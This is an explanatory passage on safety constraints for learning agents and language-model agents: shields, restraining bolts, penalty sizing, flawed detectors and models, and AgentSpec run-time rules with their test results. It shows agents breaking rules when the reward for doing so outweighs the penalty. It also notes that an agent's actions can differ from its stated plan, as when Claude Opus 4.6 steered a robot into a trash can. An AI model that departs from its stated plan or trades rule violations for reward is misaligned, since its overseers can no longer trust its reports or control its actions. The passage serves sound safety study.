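These proofs apply to a finished policy, whereas a shield constrains an agent while it is still learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), the designer writes a safety rule in LTL and a rough model of what each action could lead to. An algorithm combines them into a table of the safe actions in every situation. The shield can either give the agent the safe actions before it chooses or replace an unsafe choice afterward.

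One of their grid worlds contains bombs, and the robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. It must also avoid walls. Suppose a bomb covers three squares of an east–west corridor and the robot arrives from the west. It has to move one square at every step:

| Robot's position | Steps in a row on the bomb | Moves the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| Just west of the bomb | 0 | East or west |
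| First bomb square | 1 | West |
| Second bomb square | 2 | None, because both neighboring squares are also on the bomb |

The robot can reach the second square without breaking the rule, but every move from there breaks it. The algorithm finds such dead ends by working backward from violations. The shield therefore blocks the move east from the first square, because that move would make a violation unavoidable. If the bomb covered only two squares, the shield would let the robot cross.

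A program that leaves out unsafe moves can have the same effect, but its designer has to find the dead ends by hand. The shield also blocks no more moves than it must, given the rule and the model.

Alshiekh and colleagues computed the shield for their 9-by-9 grid in two seconds. The shielded agent never broke the rules and learned faster than an unshielded one, partly because it could learn from several rejected actions in one step. An unshielded agent given large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the maximum reward. In the Atari game Seaquest, a shield forced the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing the agent's score. The shield has to stay on after training because the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions itself.

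### Restraining bolts and penalties that are too small

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a device that gives an agent extra reward when the agent's history satisfies a logical formula. It is named after a harsher device in *Star Wars*. The bolt can use facts the agent doesn't observe. For example, a robot serving drinks at a party may have no information about guests' ages, but the bolt can use their ages to reward the robot for not serving alcohol to minors. Like a reward machine, the bolt tracks progress and shows it to the agent.

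Despite its name, the bolt does not block any action. De Giacomo and colleagues promise only that the agent will learn to follow the rule "as much as possible", and the result depends on the size of the extra reward. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each guest it serves, the bar has only beer, and the bolt adds 10 if no minor gets any:

| Party of 30 guests | Reward for serving adults only | Reward for serving everyone |
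|---|---|---|
| 8 minors | 22 + 10 = 32 | 30 |
| 12 minors | 18 + 10 = 28 | 30 |

The best policy obeys the rule at the first party and breaks it at the second. Before choosing the bonus, a designer would have to know how much the robot could gain from breaking the rule.

A reward machine that only withholds reward can deter even less. Suppose breaking a decoration ends the coffee errand with no reward, but each step now carries a penalty of 0.1. Without discounting, an agent holding coffee 15 steps from the office gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 for delivering it. Stepping on a decoration in the next square gets it −0.1, so it does better by breaking the decoration.

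*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) argues against treating violations as a penalty because, if rewards have no upper limit, some reward may outweigh the penalty. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation also fails, since it would raise a reward of −5 to 0 and leave a second violation unpunished. The paper's agent instead keeps one Q-function for reward and another for expected violations. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) similarly punishes violations through a second reward function.

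An agent that keeps separate values for violations and reward can first select the actions with the fewest expected violations, then use reward only to choose among them. The party robot would then refuse to serve minors no matter how many came. But it would still have to learn which actions lead to violations, so it could break the rule during training. A correct shield would prevent this.

### Correct labels, models and rules

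All these guarantees depend on information the designer supplies. A shield can block a step onto a decoration only if the detector recognizes the decoration. If the detector misses one in 100, independently each time, an agent that would otherwise step on decorations 100 times has a 63% chance of breaking at least one.

The designer's model can also be wrong. Suppose it leaves out a slippery patch of floor, where an agent has a 2% chance of sliding into a decoration each time it steps beside one. The shield would treat those steps as safe, but ten of them would carry an 18% risk of hitting a decoration. Alshiekh and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows. Withholding reward and adding penalties need no such model, but they guarantee less.

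Finally, the rule may not mean what its author intended. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) warns that software will apply an LTL property even if the user has misunderstood it. Siu and colleagues describe earlier work in which students and researchers who knew LTL misunderstood terms such as "eventually" and "until". Their own participants often accepted faulty rules, so a second reader may not be enough. Testing the rule on example histories, including some that it should reject, is probably a better check.

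### Run-time rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent that uses general tools has far too many possible actions for a table of safe ones. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, let users write separate rules for particular risks. Each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. Their first example covers an agent that can send money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
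check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Just before the agent makes a transfer, the system checks whether the recipient is a family member. If not, it pauses and asks the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action, or have the language model reconsider. Reconsidering gives the weakest protection because it relies on the model's judgment again.

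Wang and colleagues first tested rules they had written themselves. Given 750 risky programming requests, the agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Of the 89 programs the rules did not flag, 58 belonged to two categories where the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. Excluding those two categories, the rules flagged 91%. The researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless, or about one in six.

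The rules stopped a simulated household robot from completing any hazardous task in ten categories. Without them, the robot had completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With the rules, its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The rules also prevented violations in all eight driving scenarios tested, and checking them took milliseconds.

These results show that rules can stop hazards their authors have anticipated. Wang and colleagues wrote the programming rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, so the results are weak evidence about unexpected ones. In another test, OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, wrote the rules after seeing a tenth of the programming and household cases. On the remaining cases, its rules caught 87% of the risky code but only 71% of the household hazards. o1 saw no example cases for driving, and its rules prevented violations in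 five of the eight driving scenarios.

### Stated plans and actual behavior

Run-time rules check an action just before it happens, so they work even if the agent doesn't follow its stated plan. An agent's actions can differ from its words, as they did with the data-curation agents and when Claude Opus 4.6 steered a robot into a trash can, but these cases don't show how often this happens.

An agent's behavior matches its plan more closely when software carries out the plan directly. If the plan is a program, the computer runs the steps as written, so any mismatch must come from the functions they call or from what happens in the world. If the plan is a paragraph in a prompt, the model chooses each action and may depart from the plan at any step. A developer can compare the plan with a log of actions only if the plan's instructions are specific enough, like "check the file before deleting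 it" rather than "work carefully."
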